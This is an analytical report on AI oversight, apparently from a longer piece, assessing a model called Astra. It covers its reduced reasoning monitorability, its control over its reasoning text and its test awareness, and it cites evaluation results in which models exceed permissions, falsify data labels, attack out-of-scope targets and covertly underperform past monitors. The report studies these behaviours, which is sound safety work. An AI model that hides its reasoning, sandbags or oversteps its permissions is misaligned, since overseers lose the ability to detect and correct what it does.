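Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may contain less of what an auditor needs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra's monitorability was lower than Sol's. Monitorability here means how well another system can detect what a model did, and why, from its text and actions.

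OpenAI tested this by having a second model answer questions about Astra's behaviour, given only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. When the second model saw only the reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. Most of the gap closed when Astra's reasoning was longer.

The gap remained in two of the tests. In one, which used health questions, the patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that opinion. The justification "Reliable delivery at a fair price" could mislead in the same way, and reading more text like it would not help.

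From actions and final answers alone, however, Astra was easier to monitor than Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. With access to everything, the second model still generally did worse with Astra.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one experiment, Astra wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor would read it, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every violation there.

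OpenAI found no sign that Astra can disguise a long chain of reasoning as unrelated text, which agrees with Schulz and colleagues' results for earlier models. When Astra had to solve hard mathematics problems on the side without being noticed, a monitor with the full record always detected the extra work. OpenAI concludes that Astra could evade monitoring mostly on tasks that need no written reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but the range of such tasks is what has grown most.

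OpenAI has not explained the change and is still investigating its causes. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text during training, and quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being an important cause of the lower monitorability. OpenAI has far more data, but its statement about the architecture covers only Astra's control over its reasoning.

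A firm that buys answers from OpenAI may not receive the reasoning behind them. AISI found that OpenAI's service did not consistently provide summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks. The firm's program could therefore store everything it received and still have an incomplete record.

### Whether a call can predict the program

To exclude H because of the sort, the model has to predict during the call that a sort will follow. This should be easier because models are trained on enormous amounts of program code, and many wrappers do conventional things such as scoring options and keeping the best few. No published test seems to measure how well a model can predict, from inside one call, what the surrounding program will do with its answer.

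The indirect evidence suggests this ability is growing. One of the LessWrong tests, "test case prediction", appears to ask how a piece of code will behave. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 54% of the questions right and Astra got 98%. But predicting what code will do is easier when the code is in the prompt than when the model has to guess it, and the purchasing program's prompts contain no code.

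AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks come closer to testing whether a model can predict a program. Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions and got only automated replies. It sometimes went ahead anyway, in some cases after noting in its reasoning that the replies were automated. It also correctly identified some inaccuracies in the simulation. So Astra can sometimes recognise that it is dealing with a program, which is a first step towards predicting what that program will do.

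The programmers can make prediction harder by leaving the later steps out of the prompts and not showing the calls earlier purchases, but a call can simply be biased towards B without predicting anything.

### Whether models are inclined to misuse these abilities

Astra behaves better than Sol on most of the published tests. One of OpenAI's tests draws on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permissions. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

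Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found a similar difference. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

AISI's results are less favourable. Astra attacked internet targets outside the intended scope of the task in 60 of 499 simulated cybersecurity runs where the instructions did not mention internet access. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions explicitly ruled it out.

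The low rates are hard to interpret because Astra often writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the lower setting. Normally, no failures in 20,000 runs would put the true rate below about 1 in 6,700 with 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in real work, which is in doubt. Apollo says the low rates are not substantial evidence either way.

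Astra's awareness of tests could also have made its behaviour worse than it would be in reality. If it attacked the targets in AISI's tasks only because it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, it might leave real ones alone. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this is so.

These tests concern sabotage, deception and breaking into systems. None involves a call that returns scores to a fixed program, or a preference as mild as favouring one supplier. A model could behave perfectly on all of them and still have learned from its training data to favour large, well-known suppliers.

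### Whether oversight will fade

If calls continue to grow and models write down less of what they do, oversight through records weakens even if nobody changes the wrapper. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the system card, predicts that monitoring will very likely stop serving its current purpose within a year. OpenAI is less definite, but says that if future models show similar decreases, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

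One reader of the LessWrong estimate was somewhat more hopeful. The reader thought 15 to 60 minutes of silent reasoning is not enough for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if AI companies are competent and Astra did not deliberately underperform in the measurements. But the reader doubted both conditions and found the trend extremely concerning.

These forecasts mostly concern agents that work freely for long periods. A firm with a fixed program can give a model smaller pieces of work than the largest it can handle.

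### What small pieces cost

The firm could use Claude Opus 4.6 and still divide the 8-hour job into 138 pieces. Each piece would be much shorter than the model's time horizon and much more likely to succeed than with GPT-4. This would bring back the 137 hand-overs, but somebody would have to check them.

Suppose a reviewer needs 3 minutes to understand the context of each piece, plus 6 minutes for every hour of work in it. Reviewing 138 pieces would take 7 hours and 42 minutes, nearly as long as doing the job by hand. Reviewing 8 pieces would take 72 minutes, and reviewing one would take 51. These times are invented, but any fixed review time per piece has a similar effect. Very small pieces are practical only if code does most of the checking. Going from one piece to eight, however, adds only 21 minutes and gives the reviewer seven chances to stop the job.

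Dividing the work may also make the results worse, though the evidence is patchy. Schlag and colleagues' program raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points in 2023, but with a model that was weak by current standards. The firm would need a comparison, on ordinary business tasks, between a 2026 model in a detailed wrapper and the same model with a few simple tools. Few such comparisons seem to have been published.

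Related results suggest that dividing the work hurts performance less when programmers can foresee the steps. In the Towers of Hanoi, every step was known in advance, and a system completed a million tiny pieces without an error. But on tasks about industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues' protected agents succeeded less often, even with the strongest models, largely because the planner had to finalize the program before seeing the data. Their wrapper was designed for security, so some of the loss may come from that design rather than from dividing the work.

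Choosing office chairs from a directory is a fairly predictable task, so the firm may lose little by keeping its three calls separate. It would lose more in a negotiation with a supplier, where each step depends on the last reply. If a rival gets the same chairs faster by giving the whole job to one agent, the firm also has to decide whether the extra lines in its record justify being slower.

### Stronger models as checkers

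Stronger models could also help the auditor, because they can review other models' work. In several of the LessWrong tests, a model has to flag misbehaviour in a record. The table gives the share of bad cases each model caught with false alarms limited to 1.5% of innocent cases. Both models answered without written reasoning.

| What the model had to detect | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, from an agent's actions alone | 56% | 54% |
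| Sabotage, from actions and written reasoning | 99% | 99% |
| Sabotage in AI-written code | 90% | 100% |
| Deliberately poor work | 18% | 73% |
| Tampering with training (36 cases) | 66% | 53% |

Astra is much better than the weaker model at detecting deliberately poor work, but no better at detecting sabotage from actions alone. Access to the written reasoning made far more difference to sabotage detection than using the stronger model did. If newer models write less reasoning, checkers could lose more from its absence than they gain from becoming more capable. Both models might do better as checkers if they could reason in writing first, so these figures may understate their ability.

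OpenAI's monitors were much better at catching models that had to take conspicuous actions than models that only had to give worse answers. In a test where models were instructed to secretly sabotage OpenAI's systems, a monitor with access to the full record missed almost nothing. But when OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test, the first stage of its production monitoring flagged almost none of the cases for either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly.

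The scoring call in the purchasing program is much closer to the multiple-choice test, because it takes no actions and returns only a few short answers. A stronger checker could rescore the suppliers, perhaps more accurately, which would help the firm find errors over many purchases. For one purchase, it would only give the auditor a second opinion about B, which might have the same bias if both models came from the same developer.
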